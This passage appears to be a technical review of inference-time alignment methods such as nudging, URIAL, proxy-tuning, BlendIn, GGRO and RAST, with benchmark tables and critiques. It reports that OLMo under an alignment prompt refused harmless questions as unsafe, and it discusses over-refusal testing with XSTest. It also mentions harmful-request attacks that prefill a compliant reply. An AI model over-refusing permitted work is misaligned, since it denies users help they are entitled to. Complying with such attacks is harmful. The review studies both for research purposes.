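4. If the small model ends its reply within those 16 tokens, the whole draft joins the reply and generation stops.
5. Otherwise only the first word of the draft joins the reply, and the method returns to step 2.

Generation also stops once the reply reaches 512 tokens.

The small model supplies a whole word because the base model can turn a single token into a different word. On arithmetic problems, the small Llama-2 model usually opened with "Sure", which the base model often completed to "Surely", and this tended to lead to worse answers. Exchanging whole words also lets models with different vocabularies work together.

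Only the small model can end a reply, and only when the base model has low confidence. This usually works, presumably because many things could follow a finished answer. But a base model that has started repeating itself can be very confident, so Fei and colleagues added a rule. If the base model writes more than 16 tokens in a row that already appear in the reply, the method discards them and turns to the small model. If the small model then produces the same word three times in a row, generation stops.

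In one arithmetic problem, 39 girls and 4 boys try out for a basketball team and 26 get called back. Asked how many didn't make the cut, Llama-2-70b immediately answered 21. When Llama-2-13b-chat nudged it, the first nudge opened the reply with "Sure, I'd", and a later one, "So, let's", led into a step-by-step solution that reached the correct answer, 17. Neither nudge contained a number or any information about the problem.

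### A confident mistake

In the Yo-Yo Ma example, the large base model gives "1955" a probability of 0.60. This is above the threshold of 0.4, so the base model counts as confident and "1955" goes into the reply. The small aligned model would have given "1955" a probability of only 0.04, but nudging doesn't use its prediction here. Using the logit difference would very probably have produced "Paris" instead.

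With a threshold of 0.7, the small model would choose the city, but it assigns Paris and Beijing equal probability. The large model's strong preference for Paris would have no effect. Nudging takes each word from one model or the other, so it cannot use the small model to favor naming a place and the large model to determine which one.

Nudging works best when the words that set the style are separate from the words that state the facts, as they usually are in a full sentence. If the small model's first words lead to "Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace is", the large model can supply "Paris" with confidence. Fei and colleagues encouraged this separation by asking for the reasoning steps in their benchmark prompts, partly to get longer answers that would make better use of the nudges.

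### Results on standard benchmarks

The main test used 11 benchmarks: three sets of arithmetic problems, five of commonsense reasoning, two of symbolic puzzles, and MMLU. The prompts contained no worked examples. For arithmetic, the last number in the reply counted as the answer. For the other tasks, GPT-4o compared each reply with the correct answer. Fei and colleagues used a threshold of 0.4 for Llama-2 and 0.3 for the other two families because these gave the best results, so the scores may slightly overstate how well the method works.

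| | Llama-2 (70B, 7B) | Gemma-2 (27B, 2B) | OLMo (7B, 1B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large base model | 33.8 | 12.4 | 28.9 |
| Small aligned model | 42.5 | 55.7 | 31.3 |
| Nudging | 57.9 | 70.3 | 40.8 |
| Large aligned model | 56.7 | 74.4 | 39.2 |
| Gap closed by nudging (%) | 105 | 93 | 116 |
| Gap closed by small model alone (%) | 38 | 70 | 23 |

Nudging beat the small aligned model, the most relevant baseline, by about 15 points for Llama-2 and Gemma-2 and by 9.5 for OLMo. These gains are large, and bigger than most of those Liu and colleagues found with proxy-tuning.

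Nudging compares less well with the large aligned models than the averages suggest, because its two wins, with Llama-2 and OLMo, each depend on one dataset. For Llama-2 this is Coin Flip, in which several people either turn a coin over or leave it, and the model has to work out which side ends up on top. Llama-2-70b-chat scored 38.3 percent and the aligned Gemma-2-27b scored 11.3 percent, because they tended to reply that the chance was 50 percent. Nudging scored 57.4 percent with Llama-2 and 42.7 percent with Gemma-2, but guessing would get about half right because there are only two possible answers.

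Without Coin Flip, nudged Llama-2 averages 57.9 and the aligned model 58.6, while nudged Gemma-2 averages about 73 and its aligned model 81. OLMo's result depends on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems on which nudging scored 71.1 percent and the aligned model 32.8. Without it, nudging averages 37.8 and the aligned model 39.8. Nudging therefore nearly matches direct alignment for Llama-2 and OLMo, but not for Gemma-2, which has by far the strongest aligned model of the three.

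Scoring only the final number can also give credit for bad reasoning. In a problem about bees returning to a hive, nudged OLMo counted 60 departing bees as returning ones, added up the wrong totals and still got the correct answer of 75.

The most striking result is on last-letter concatenation, where a model joins the last letters of a list of words. The large unaligned model, Gemma-2-27b, solved 6.7 percent of the puzzles and the small aligned Gemma solved 4.7 percent. Together they solved 86.0 percent, compared with 82.0 percent for the large aligned model. The published scores are consistent with a test set of 150 puzzles, which would make the lead over the large aligned model only six puzzles. That lead could be due to chance, but the improvement over the unaligned model is far too large to be explained that way.

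The large base model could evidently do the task without nudging, because it also solved 62.0 percent when Fei and colleagues prompted it with three example conversations and used no small model. With OLMo, however, the base model, both aligned models and the nudged combination all scored zero, so there was no ability for nudging to bring out.

### Why the base models score so low

Gemma-2-27b's average score of 12.4 percent badly understates what it can do. It scored 7.9 percent on judging whether statements about sports are plausible and 21.3 percent on StrategyQA. Both tests use yes-or-no questions, and guessing would get about half of them right, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer.

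One arithmetic problem shows how this happens. Richard, Jerry and Robert share 60 cherries, and the question is how many more Robert has than Jerry. Without nudging, Gemma-2-27b wrote a list of eight generic questions, such as what information it needed, and then answered them one by one. It correctly worked out that Richard had 20 cherries and set up the right equation for Jerry's, but the reply broke off before solving it. With nudging, the model went straight to the calculation and reached the correct answer of 20.

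As with proxy-tuning, much of nudging's gain over the base model comes from getting it to produce a usable answer. A good prompt can do some of this too, so a prompted base model is a useful baseline.

### Alignment by prompt alone

Lin and colleagues had already developed such a prompt. Their method, URIAL, is a form of in-context alignment, which uses text in the prompt to make a base model behave like an aligned one. The prompt describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, then gives three example questions with carefully written answers. The answers usually engage with the question first, then go through numbered points and end with a short summary. In one example, a user asks for advice on torturing a friend who stole money, and the answer explains the ethical problem and offers constructive suggestions instead. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long and stays the same for every user.

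Lin and colleagues tested URIAL on their 1,000 instructions, with GPT-4 or ChatGPT scoring six qualities of each response from 1 to 5. Llama-2-70b averaged 3.33 with a simple template and 4.74 with URIAL, while its aligned chat version averaged 4.67. Mistral-7b with URIAL scored 4.63, also beating its official instruction-tuned version, which scored 4.44. The weaker Llama-2-7b scored 4.33 with URIAL, below its chat version's 4.47.

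These wins did not generalise well. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tested URIAL with more base models on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations. Only Llama-2-70b and Mistral-7b, both from the original study, matched their official instruction-tuned versions on the first turn. On the second turn, base models with URIAL scored significantly worse than the tuned models, possibly because the prompt contains no example of a longer conversation.

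Fei and colleagues compared the same kind of prompt with nudging. The open-instruction scores in the table average five qualities and leave out safety.

| | Llama-2-70b | Gemma-2-27b | OLMo-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 benchmarks, base model | 33.8 | 12.4 | 28.9 |
| 11 benchmarks, in-context alignment | 46.6 | 59.8 | 16.2 |
| 11 benchmarks, nudging | 57.9 | 70.3 | 40.8 |
| Open instructions, in-context alignment | 4.39 | 4.45 | 3.25 |
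| Open instructions, nudging | 4.24 | 4.41 | 3.28 |

(The paper's summary gives 47.6 for Llama-2 with in-context alignment, but its scores for the individual tasks average 46.6.)

With the prompt alone and no words from the small model, Gemma-2 achieved about four fifths of nudging's improvement on the benchmarks. It did better than with nudging on two benchmarks that mostly test knowledge, MMLU (70.4 versus 66.8 percent) and the science questions of ARC-Challenge (90.1 versus 88.9 percent). Llama-2 showed the same pattern, with larger differences.

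Nudging's higher average comes mainly from tasks where the prompt hurt performance. With the prompt, OLMo refused harmless questions because it treated them as unsafe. It scored zero on Coin Flip and 3.1 percent on a commonsense test where the plain base model scored 71.0 percent. Nudging is more dependable across tasks, but with a strong base model and ordinary questions, a good prompt is probably worth trying first.

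### Open-ended instructions

On the open instructions, GPT-4o rated nudged models about as highly as the large aligned models for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. Fei and colleagues raised OLMo's threshold to 0.5 and Gemma-2's to 0.4 for this test. The small model supplied 15.7 percent of the tokens for Llama-2, 5.5 percent for Gemma-2 and 17.9 percent for OLMo.

The text sometimes reads awkwardly where one model takes over from the other. Nudged Llama-2 answered the question about regular password changes sensibly and stopped when it had finished, unlike the base model. But its reply opened with "As a helpful assistant, you are correct", which calls the user the assistant, and near the end it wrote "Those this helps!" These mistakes do little harm in a chat and barely affect the average scores.

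*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) repeated the nudging experiment with Llama-3-70B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to study why aligned models give less varied output than base models. A few stylistic words from the small model were enough to make the large base model's output similarly narrow. Most of the nudges in this experiment came early in the reply, as *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports. This supports the idea that the opening words account for much of nudging's effect, but the experiment concerns the variety of the replies, not their quality.

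### Comparison with averaging and proxy-tuning

Fei and colleagues also compared nudging with two methods that combine the models at every token, using up to 200 questions from each benchmark.

| | Llama-2 | Gemma-2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging the two models' probabilities | 48.0 | 65.9 | 36.9 |
| Proxy-tuning | 53.2 | 61.2 | 36.3 |
| Nudging | 58.0 | 70.9 | 42.0 |

Nudging scored highest in all three families and ran much faster in this setup. But much of its lead with Gemma-2 again comes from last-letter concatenation, where it scored 86.0 percent, compared with 49.3 for averaging and 25.3 for proxy-tuning. Without that task, its lead shrinks from 5.0 to 1.9 points over averaging and from 9.7 to 4.6 over proxy-tuning. With Gemma-2, proxy-tuning did better than nudging on all three sets of arithmetic problems.

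The baselines also used less information than they could have. The averaging method used only each model's five most likely tokens, and proxy-tuning used only tokens that ranked in the top 100 for all three of its models. This doesn't seem to have severely hurt proxy-tuning, which scored 42.5 percent on arithmetic with Llama-2-70b, compared with 32.0 percent in Liu and colleagues' own test, though this is only a rough check because the prompts and questions differed. Fei and colleagues chose nudging's threshold for each model family but did not similarly tune proxy-tuning's strength for the comparison.

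### Which model matters more?

To find out how much each model contributes, Fei and colleagues tested Gemma-2 models of different sizes on arithmetic, MMLU and ARC-Challenge. A larger base model improved performance substantially, while a larger nudging model made little difference. They conclude that alignment adds only minor abilities and that core abilities come from pretraining.

This doesn't explain why nudging reached only 74.6 percent on arithmetic with Gemma-2-27b when the aligned version scored 85.4. If a larger nudging model barely helps, the small model's size is not the main cause of the gap. Direct alignment probably also improved the arithmetic at points where the base model is confident, and nudging doesn't intervene there.

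The choice of small model matters more when the small and base models come from different families. Because the models exchange words, an older small model can nudge a newer base model. Fei and colleagues tried this with Gemma-2-27b.

| | Arithmetic (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27b nudged by OLMo-7b's aligned version | 43.3 | 64.4 |
| Gemma-2-27b nudged by Llama-2-7b-chat | 65.3 | 67.0 |
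| Gemma-2-27b nudged by aligned Gemma-2-2b | 74.6 | 66.8 |
| Gemma-2-27b with in-context alignment | 70.2 | 70.4 |
| Gemma-2-27b's aligned version | 85.4 | 75.1 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 48.5 | 57.4 |

The paper highlights that Llama-2-7b-chat and Gemma-2-27b together beat Llama-2-70b-chat, which is useful for a developer who has an old aligned model and a new base model. But Gemma-2 is a newer and stronger family, and even its 2-billion-parameter aligned model alone scores 63.8 percent on arithmetic, beating Llama-2-70b-chat. The combination also scored 20 points below Gemma-2-27b's own aligned version and did worse on both tests than the same base model with a good prompt.

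The two 7-billion-parameter nudging models differ by 22 points on arithmetic but by less than three on MMLU. A nudge can determine how the base model sets out a calculation, which may be why a poor nudging model hurts arithmetic more. A small aligned model therefore seems to be enough within the Gemma-2 family, but this doesn't seem to hold for every small aligned model.

### Choosing the threshold

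At a threshold of 0, the base model never counts as unsure and the small model never contributes. Above 1, the small model writes the entire reply. Fei and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 for all three families on arithmetic, MMLU and ARC-Challenge. The small model's share of the text rose slowly with the threshold, and results stayed strong between 0.2 and 0.5. They recommend 0.3 or 0.4.

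The same range worked for three families, but a threshold that suits the average question can still be wrong for a particular token, as in the Yo-Yo Ma example. The threshold also applies only to the large model's uncertainty. *To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) points out that nudging never checks whether the small model's suggestion is reliable, and reports that results varied widely across newer pairs of models.

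### A hard instruction and a stronger small model

Fei and colleagues describe two kinds of failure in their appendices. The first involves a request for a sentence of praise in which every word begins with Y. Llama-2-70b alone made a reasonable attempt, using words such as "young", "yummy" and "yodeling", before it began to repeat itself. The nudged version introduced the sentence, then wrote "You are a helpful assistant." Nudged Gemma-2-27b wrote only that line.

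The same words open the prompt that Fei and colleagues used for these instructions. The nudge "You" probably led the base model to copy that line with enough confidence to stay above the threshold. OLMo-7b failed differently. Its confidence was below the threshold at every token, so the small model wrote the whole reply: "Yay! You've completed you're task with delight." The large aligned models didn't follow the rule strictly either, so this is a hard test, but nudging turned a partial success into a complete failure for Llama-2 and Gemma-2.

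In the second case, Llama-3, nudging the 70B base model with the aligned 8B model often did worse than using the 8B model alone.

| | Llama-3-70b base | Llama-3-8b aligned | Nudging | Llama-3-70b aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM (%) | 39.7 | 73.3 | 68.5 | 82.8 |
| SVAMP, also arithmetic (%) | 51.0 | 78.0 | 70.3 | 84.3 |
| MMLU (%) | 57.9 | 64.9 | 66.2 | 78.4 |
| Last-letter concatenation (%) | 34.0 | 21.3 | 42.0 | 2.7 |

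(The aligned 70B model's 2.7 percent is misleading. It wrote the letters in capitals, which the scoring marked as wrong, and its score rises to 94 percent if case is ignored.)

Fei and colleagues attribute the arithmetic results to Llama-3's further training, which specifically strengthened mathematics, coding and reasoning as well as instruction following. On MATH, a set of harder problems, the aligned 8B model scored 51.9 percent without examples, while the 70B base model scored 41.4 percent with them. The small model was therefore better at solving the problems as well as at presenting the answer, but nudging left most of the calculation to the large model.

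## When does the small model make the large one worse?

In the Llama-3 experiment, nudging helped the large base model solve more arithmetic problems, but the small aligned model solved even more alone. In 2026, Gan and colleagues independently tested nudging on more pairs of recent models and found that the large model did better without help in several cases.

### Nine pairs of newer models

Gan and colleagues used three small aligned models (Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Gemma-3-1b-it and Qwen3-1.7B) to guide each of three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9b and Qwen3-8B-Base), making nine pairs. They set the uncertainty threshold to 0.4. The six benchmarks were GSM8K (called GSM in some earlier papers), MMLU, ARC-Challenge, TruthfulQA and two safety tests, XSTest and JustEval-Safe.

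The results depended heavily on the guide, and a guide from the same family as the base model did not always help. Qwen3-1.7B made Qwen3-8B-Base worse on all six benchmarks, while the Gemma guide raised the same base model's GSM8K accuracy by 23 points. With the other two base models, the Qwen guide improved some benchmark scores and lowered others. The Llama and Gemma guides were generally more successful, and they did about as well outside their own families as within them.

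The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the six pairs with a Llama or Gemma base model, on 100 questions from each benchmark.

| Guide and base model | GSM8K, base alone | GSM8K, nudged | GSM8K, base model's aligned version | TruthfulQA, base alone | TruthfulQA, guide alone | TruthfulQA, nudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen guiding Llama | 11 | 27 | 87 | 40 | 48 | 48 |
| Gemma guiding Llama | 11 | 59 | 87 | 40 | 46 | 45 |
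| Llama guiding Llama | 11 | 58 | 87 | 40 | 50 | 51 |
| Qwen guiding Gemma | 32 | 54 | 86 | 58 | 48 | 40 |
| Llama guiding Gemma | 32 | 67 | 86 | 58 | 50 | 47 |
| Gemma guiding Gemma | 32 | 66 | 86 | 58 | 46 | 43 |

All six pairs beat the base model on GSM8K, by 16 to 48 points, but they closed only 21 to 65 percent of the gap to the directly aligned models. This falls short of the near-parity that Fei and colleagues reported for Llama-2 and OLMo, but it is consistent with their arithmetic results for Gemma-2 and Llama-3, where the nudged models also finished well behind their aligned versions. The newer test also used much smaller models, so the base models had less ability for nudging to bring out.

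The implementation may also have contributed. Gan and colleagues describe the guide as supplying one token at each uncertain position, whereas in the original method it supplies a whole word, which tended to give better answers.

Nudging clearly did harm on TruthfulQA, where Gemma-2-9b got 58 percent right by itself and only 40 to 47 percent with a guide. All three guides scored lower than Gemma-2-9b when they answered alone, and nudging lowered its score to their level or below. Llama-3.1-8B got 40 percent by itself, lower than any of the guides, and all three improved it. In these six pairs, the small model helped on TruthfulQA when it was better at the task than the large one and hurt when it was worse.

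This could also explain the failure with Qwen3-8B-Base, if that model already answers questions well enough that a 1.7-billion-parameter guide mostly replaces good words with worse ones. It doesn't explain why the smaller Gemma guide helped so much on GSM8K, so something about the Qwen guide probably contributed too.

Even where nudging helped on TruthfulQA, it beat the small model alone by at most one question in 100, so running only the small model would have worked about as well.

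The XSTest scores are much harder to interpret. XSTest has 450 prompts that test whether a model refuses dangerous requests without also refusing harmless ones that sound similar. On the 100-prompt sample, the Llama and Gemma guides scored 94 and 96 percent alone, but the directly aligned 8- and 9-billion-parameter models scored only 14 or 15 percent. It would be strange for the larger aligned models to be that much worse than smaller models from the same families.

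Scores on the full XSTest set are very different from those on the 100-prompt sample. Gemma-2-9b with the Llama guide scored 10 percent on the sample and 90 percent on the full set. If it got only 10 of the sampled prompts right, it could score at most 80 percent on the full set, even with all the other 350 right. The scoring or the prompts must therefore have differed between the two runs, so the sample results can't be used as evidence about nudging.

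### Do more interventions cause worse answers?

Gan and colleagues also measured the intervention rate, the share of tokens that the guide supplied. Across the nine pairs, a higher rate correlated with worse performance, and the correlation was statistically significant on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and XSTest. Results were generally poor when the guide supplied more than 20 percent of the tokens. They call this the "intervention paradox" because one would expect more help from an aligned model to improve the answers.

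The proposed explanation is that both models have difficulty with the same steps. When the base model has low confidence in the next step of a calculation, the small guide may also get it wrong. A wrong token from the guide makes the text harder to continue sensibly, so the base model's confidence drops again and the guide intervenes again. In the paper's example, one guide writes a plus sign where the solution needs a minus, then goes on to intervene at 28 percent of tokens, and the final answer is wrong. With a better guide, which intervenes at 12 percent of tokens, the final answer is correct.

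Frequent intervention could plausibly make results worse, but the correlation doesn't establish that it does. When a task is hard for a base model, the model is uncertain more often, which raises the intervention rate, and it also makes more mistakes regardless of the guide. The nine pairs also share three guides and three base models, so a single bad guide affects three of the nine points. The Qwen guide had both high intervention rates and poor results, and it could have caused much of the correlation for reasons unrelated to how often it intervened. One of the three significant correlations also comes from XSTest, where the scores are in doubt.

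Model pairs with similar intervention rates can have opposite results. On TruthfulQA, the Llama guide intervened at 20.0 percent of tokens and raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 11 points. The Gemma guide intervened at 20.9 percent and lowered Gemma-2-9b's score by 15 points. The paper illustrates the chain of errors with an example but does not test it directly. A direct test would replace one word at an uncertain position with a better or worse one and measure the base model's confidence afterwards.

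Gan and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that guides fail when they suggest tokens the base model would hardly ever use. They counted how often the guide's suggestion was among the base model's 50 most likely tokens and found no significant correlation with performance on any benchmark. The Qwen guide did badly even though its suggestions were usually among Llama's likely tokens, while the Gemma guide, whose suggestions were among them less often, did well.

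With only nine pairs, though, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 in size to be significant at the 5 percent level. The observed correlations were all below 0.26, or up to 0.35 with a stricter measure of overlap. These results make a strong relationship unlikely, but the test could easily have missed a moderate one.

They also tried capping interventions. Once the guide's share of the tokens passed 15 percent, the method rejected all further suggestions. GSM8K accuracy fell for all four pairs tested:

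| | Qwen guiding Llama | Qwen guiding Gemma | Gemma guiding Llama | Llama guiding Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudging (%) | 27 | 54 | 59 | 67 |
| Nudging with cap (%) | 25 | 46 | 55 | 58 |

Gan and colleagues conclude that a high rate of nudges is a symptom of bad suggestions. These results fit that explanation better than the idea that the number of nudges is itself the problem, because the cap did not help. The largest loss came from a pair whose average rate was already below 15 percent. This may be because nudges cluster near the start of a reply, as *Beyond Surface Alignment* found with Llama-3 models, so the running share could exceed the cap just when the nudges matter most.

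Filtering the suggestions didn't work either. One filter accepted a suggestion only if it was among the base model's likely tokens and the guide was more confident than the base model. On GSM8K, this filter lowered accuracy from 58 to 45 percent for the Llama pair and from 66 to 41 percent for the Gemma pair. When Qwen guided Llama, accuracy barely changed, going from 27 to 28 percent. The filter evidently rejected many useful suggestions along with the bad ones.

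The intervention rate may still be a useful warning sign, because a developer can measure it on about 100 prompts without knowing the right answers. When the answers are known, it would be simpler to check accuracy on the same prompts. The 20 percent threshold also applies only to nudging, at best. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* varied the share of steered tokens while keeping the models the same. Steering too many tokens could be useless or harmful in that setting too, but the best results came from steering between 20 and 80 percent of tokens.

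### BlendIn

Nudging accepts the guide's suggestion however unsure the guide is. Gan and colleagues propose a replacement, BlendIn, which mixes the two models' predictions whenever the base model's top probability is below 0.4. As before, L(v) and A(v) are the probabilities that the large base model and the small aligned model give to token v. Let L* and A* be each model's highest probability for any token, and let t be the guide's favourite token. The guide's weight g, which cannot exceed 1, is:

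g = A* / (A* + L*) + 0.1 · L(t)

BlendIn then writes the token with the highest value of:

g · A(v) + (1 − g) · L(v)

The first part of the weight gives the guide more influence when it is more confident than the base model. The second adds a small bonus if the guide's most probable token is also plausible under the base model.

Suppose the next token in a calculation should be a minus sign, and the models give these invented probabilities:

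| | "−" | "+" | "×" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large base model | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Small aligned model | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| BlendIn | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.21 |

The guide's weight is 0.45/0.83 + 0.1 × 0.30, or about 0.57. Nudging would write the plus sign, the guide's first choice, but BlendIn writes the minus sign because both models give it a fairly high probability.

BlendIn can correct the guide's mistakes only when the guide is unsure. If the guide gave the plus sign a probability of 0.90, its weight would rise to 0.73 and BlendIn would pick the plus sign. The formula implies that, if the models share a vocabulary, BlendIn always picks the guide's most probable token when the guide gives it more than about 63 percent, even if that token is wrong. For those tokens it does exactly what nudging does. Very small guides, at least, are often unsure. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust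 Your Guide Only When Certain*, found that one with 4 million parameters was unsure at most tokens.

The paper reports improvements of up to 50 percent over nudging, but these are relative gains on samples of 100 prompts. The 50 percent gain is a rise from 10 to 15 correct answers on XSTest, and another gain there, of 33 percent, is a rise from three to four. On GSM8K, the largest gain was four questions, from 27 to 31. BlendIn also failed to undo the harm on TruthfulQA, where Gemma-2-9b scored 42 to 49 percent with it, depending on the guide, compared with 58 percent alone.

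Gan and colleagues then ran three of the pairs on the full test sets, which gives a much better comparison.

| Full test set | Pair | Nudging (%) | BlendIn (%) | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen guiding Llama | 29 | 29 | 2.4 |
| GSM8K | Llama guiding Gemma | 59 | 59 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K | Qwen guiding Gemma | 50 | 50 | 2.7 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen guiding Llama | 46 | 47 | 3.4 |
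| TruthfulQA | Llama guiding Gemma | 48 | 48 | 3.4 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen guiding Gemma | 44 | 44 | 3.4 |
| XSTest | Qwen guiding Llama | 52 | 54 | 6.2 |
| XSTest | Llama guiding Gemma | 90 | 90 | 3.7 |
| XSTest | Qwen guiding Gemma | 47 | 48 | 6.2 |

Six of the nine scores did not change, and the other three rose by one or two points, well within the margins of error. The four-question gain on GSM8K disappeared. Since both methods answered the same questions, a question-by-question comparison might detect a smaller effect, but it would matter little in practice.

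Even these numbers are doubtful, because they conflict with another of the paper's tables, which compares BlendIn settings for the Qwen guide and the Llama base model, again on the full test sets. With the default settings, GSM8K accuracy is 12 percent and TruthfulQA is 30 percent in that table, compared with 29 and 47 percent in the main full-set results. Changing the uncertainty threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 raises GSM8K accuracy to 32 percent. Either the method is extremely sensitive to its settings or one of the tables contains an error. The evidence so far doesn't support choosing BlendIn over nudging for better answers.

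### Right answers that the guide buries

*Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026), a follow-up paper from the same team, suggests another reason why a guide can lower a score. The paper used BlendIn to steer Mathstral-7B, a model specialised for mathematics. The steered model often reached the right answer but then kept generating text. Mixing in the guide's predictions could prevent Mathstral from ending the reply, and the extra text could contain a different number, which was then scored as the answer.

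| Guide for Mathstral-7B | Replies that ran past a stop (%) | GSM8K correct (%) | Right answer present but not scored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 79.0 | 11.5 |
| Ministral-8B (same family) | 23.7 | 76.5 | 16.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.1 | 76.1 | 16.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.4 | 75.8 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.2 | 27.7 | 61.3 |

The Qwen guide cut accuracy from 79.0 to 27.7 percent but seems to have left most of the reasoning intact. The right answer appeared somewhere in 89.0 percent of replies with the Qwen guide and 90.5 percent with no guide (the sum of the last two columns). Some of these matches may be intermediate numbers that happened to equal the answer, but the loss still comes almost entirely from text the model wrote after it should have stopped.

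Running on doesn't always lower accuracy this much. The Llama and Gemma guides caused it just as often, but accuracy fell by only about three points. The paper finds same-family guides more predictable, but it calls choosing a better guide an unreliable remedy. Accuracy with Ministral was less than a point higher than with Llama or Gemma.

The same fault could explain some of the Qwen guide's poor results in the nine-pair test. Gan and colleagues argue that it should be rare between general-purpose models, because both have learned to follow instructions and so tend to stop at similar points. But the large models in the nine-pair test were base models, which had no such training. Searching the replies from that test for correct answers before the final number would show whether the Qwen guide spoiled the calculations or only the endings. If it spoiled only the endings, the theory that one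 bad token leads to another would explain less of the failure.

CREST steers the large model by changing its activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers, instead of directly editing its token probabilities. It takes the difference between the small model's activations for safe and unsafe text, translates it for the large model, and adds it to the large model's activations. The large model therefore still determines when generation stops. Steering changed scores on code, mathematics and medical questions by no more than one point.

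### Using a reward model instead of a guide

*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* keeps the idea of intervening where the large model is unsure but does without the small aligned model. A reward model chooses the words instead. The method, GGRO, works as follows:

1. The large model writes until its uncertainty, measured as entropy, passes a threshold. The text up to that point is one segment.
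2. The reward model scores the segment. Its gradients, which estimate how the score would change with a different token, suggest a new first token for the segment.
3. The large model rewrites the segment from that token. The method repeats this up to eight times for the larger model tested.
4. The highest-scoring version joins the reply, and the large model moves on to the next segment.

The main tests paired Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was already aligned, with a reward model of the same size. HEx-PHI tested safety with harmful requests, each followed by the start of a compliant reply. ARC-Challenge and the harder MMLU-Pro tested reasoning.

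| | Successful attacks (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 54.0 | 84.0 | 44.1 |
| Best of 64 complete replies | 34.3 | 92.8 | 52.5 |
| GGRO | 26.0 | 95.0 | 54.0 |
| GGRO without gradients | 38.0 | 93.0 | 52.9 |
| GGRO with top-token probability instead of entropy | 32.0 | 91.0 | 52.4 |

The gradients made a large difference to safety but a small one to reasoning. Without them, the method still tries several versions of each segment and keeps the best, and this alone gave most of the improvement on ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro. Adding the gradients changed the results by only about two questions on each test, out of samples of 100 and 210.

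The last row is relevant to nudging, which intervenes based on the top token's probability. Entropy did better on all three tests. The difference on the reasoning tests is again only a few questions, but it agrees with the sparse junction steering result that entropy is the most reliable signal.

GGRO also provides a cleaner test of how often to intervene, because changing its threshold doesn't change the models. On 100 harmful requests, raising the share of inserted tokens from 3.1 to 9.7 percent cut successful attacks from 38 to 26 percent. Raising it to 16.2 percent cut them only to 25 percent. Intervening more often helped little beyond 9.7 percent, but it did not make the results worse within this range.

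A different risk of relying on a reward model is that the method may find replies that score well without being better. When the researchers sampled increasing numbers of complete replies and kept the highest-scoring one, the reward continued to rise, but accuracy on MMLU-Pro peaked and then fell. GGRO's accuracy kept improving with more computation, probably because it compares only a few versions of each segment. The paper did not compare GGRO with nudging, because nudging needs a separate aligned model, so it does not show whether a reward model would have avoided the losses that Gan and colleagues found.

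## Can a small model pass on reasoning as well as style?

*LIMA* (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining and that alignment mainly teaches it a style. If this is true, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to align a model. *LIMA* therefore collected 1,000 prompts and responses, with all the responses in the style of a helpful assistant.

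If the hypothesis is right, a small model should learn a style about as well as a large one, so the logit difference should be similar at every size. Adding it to a large base model should recover nearly all the benefit of direct training. Earlier results only partly fit this, since steering with a small chat model recovered most of the gain on open-ended instructions but only about half on arithmetic.

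Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are a harder test. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Before answering, the trained models write out long solutions in which they check their steps, backtrack from mistakes and try other approaches. A small model might be able to pass on these behaviours as it would a style, but solving a hard problem also takes mathematical ability.

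### Is the hypothesis true?

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that performance on mathematics, coding and multi-step questions kept improving as they added fine-tuning examples. They call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to isolate the superficial part of alignment and add only that to a base model. This accounted for much of alignment's effect on safety and toxicity but left a clear gap in mathematics.

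Part of the dispute comes from undefined terms. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that the hypothesis's original statement doesn't define "knowledge" or "capabilities". Supporters cite how little data, or how few changed parameters, a model needs to adapt. Critics assume that a model that already has a capability should reach its best score almost immediately. Both sides' evidence can be correct, because a model could need little training to become good at mathematics and still improve with more. Steering experiments avoid some of this ambiguity because they measure how much of the gain from training a large model can come from a small one instead.

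### RAST

*RAST* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applied the proxy-tuning formula to reasoning. It added the difference in logits between a small reasoning-trained model and its base version to the logits of a large base model, at a strength of 1. The main models were Qwen2.5 base models and the versions that the SimpleRL-Zoo project had trained by reinforcement learning, without first training them on supervised examples.

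They first checked how much this training changes. They gave the 32B base model 50 solutions written by the trained 32B model, one token at a time, and its first choice matched the next token 95.2 percent of the time. The rate was 96.0 percent for the 7B model and 95.6 percent for the 14B model. Most mismatches came at words that start a check, a correction or a new approach. As in Lin and colleagues' measurement of shifted tokens, the base model was continuing a good solution, which is easier than producing one.

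The table shows average results across six mathematics tests, from the school problems of GSM8K to the AIME competition. The last column is the average of the gaps closed on the individual tests.

| Base model | Guide | Base alone | Guide alone | Combined | Base model trained directly | Gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1.5B | 39.6 | not given | 44.5 | 50.9 | 45 |
| 14B | 1.5B | 43.3 | not given | 47.1 | 53.5 | 37 |
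| 14B | 7B | 43.3 | 50.9 | 52.0 | 53.5 | 84 |
| 32B | 1.5B | 45.3 | not given | 49.3 | 58.8 | 27 |
| 32B | 7B | 45.3 | 50.9 | 53.7 | 58.8 | 63 |
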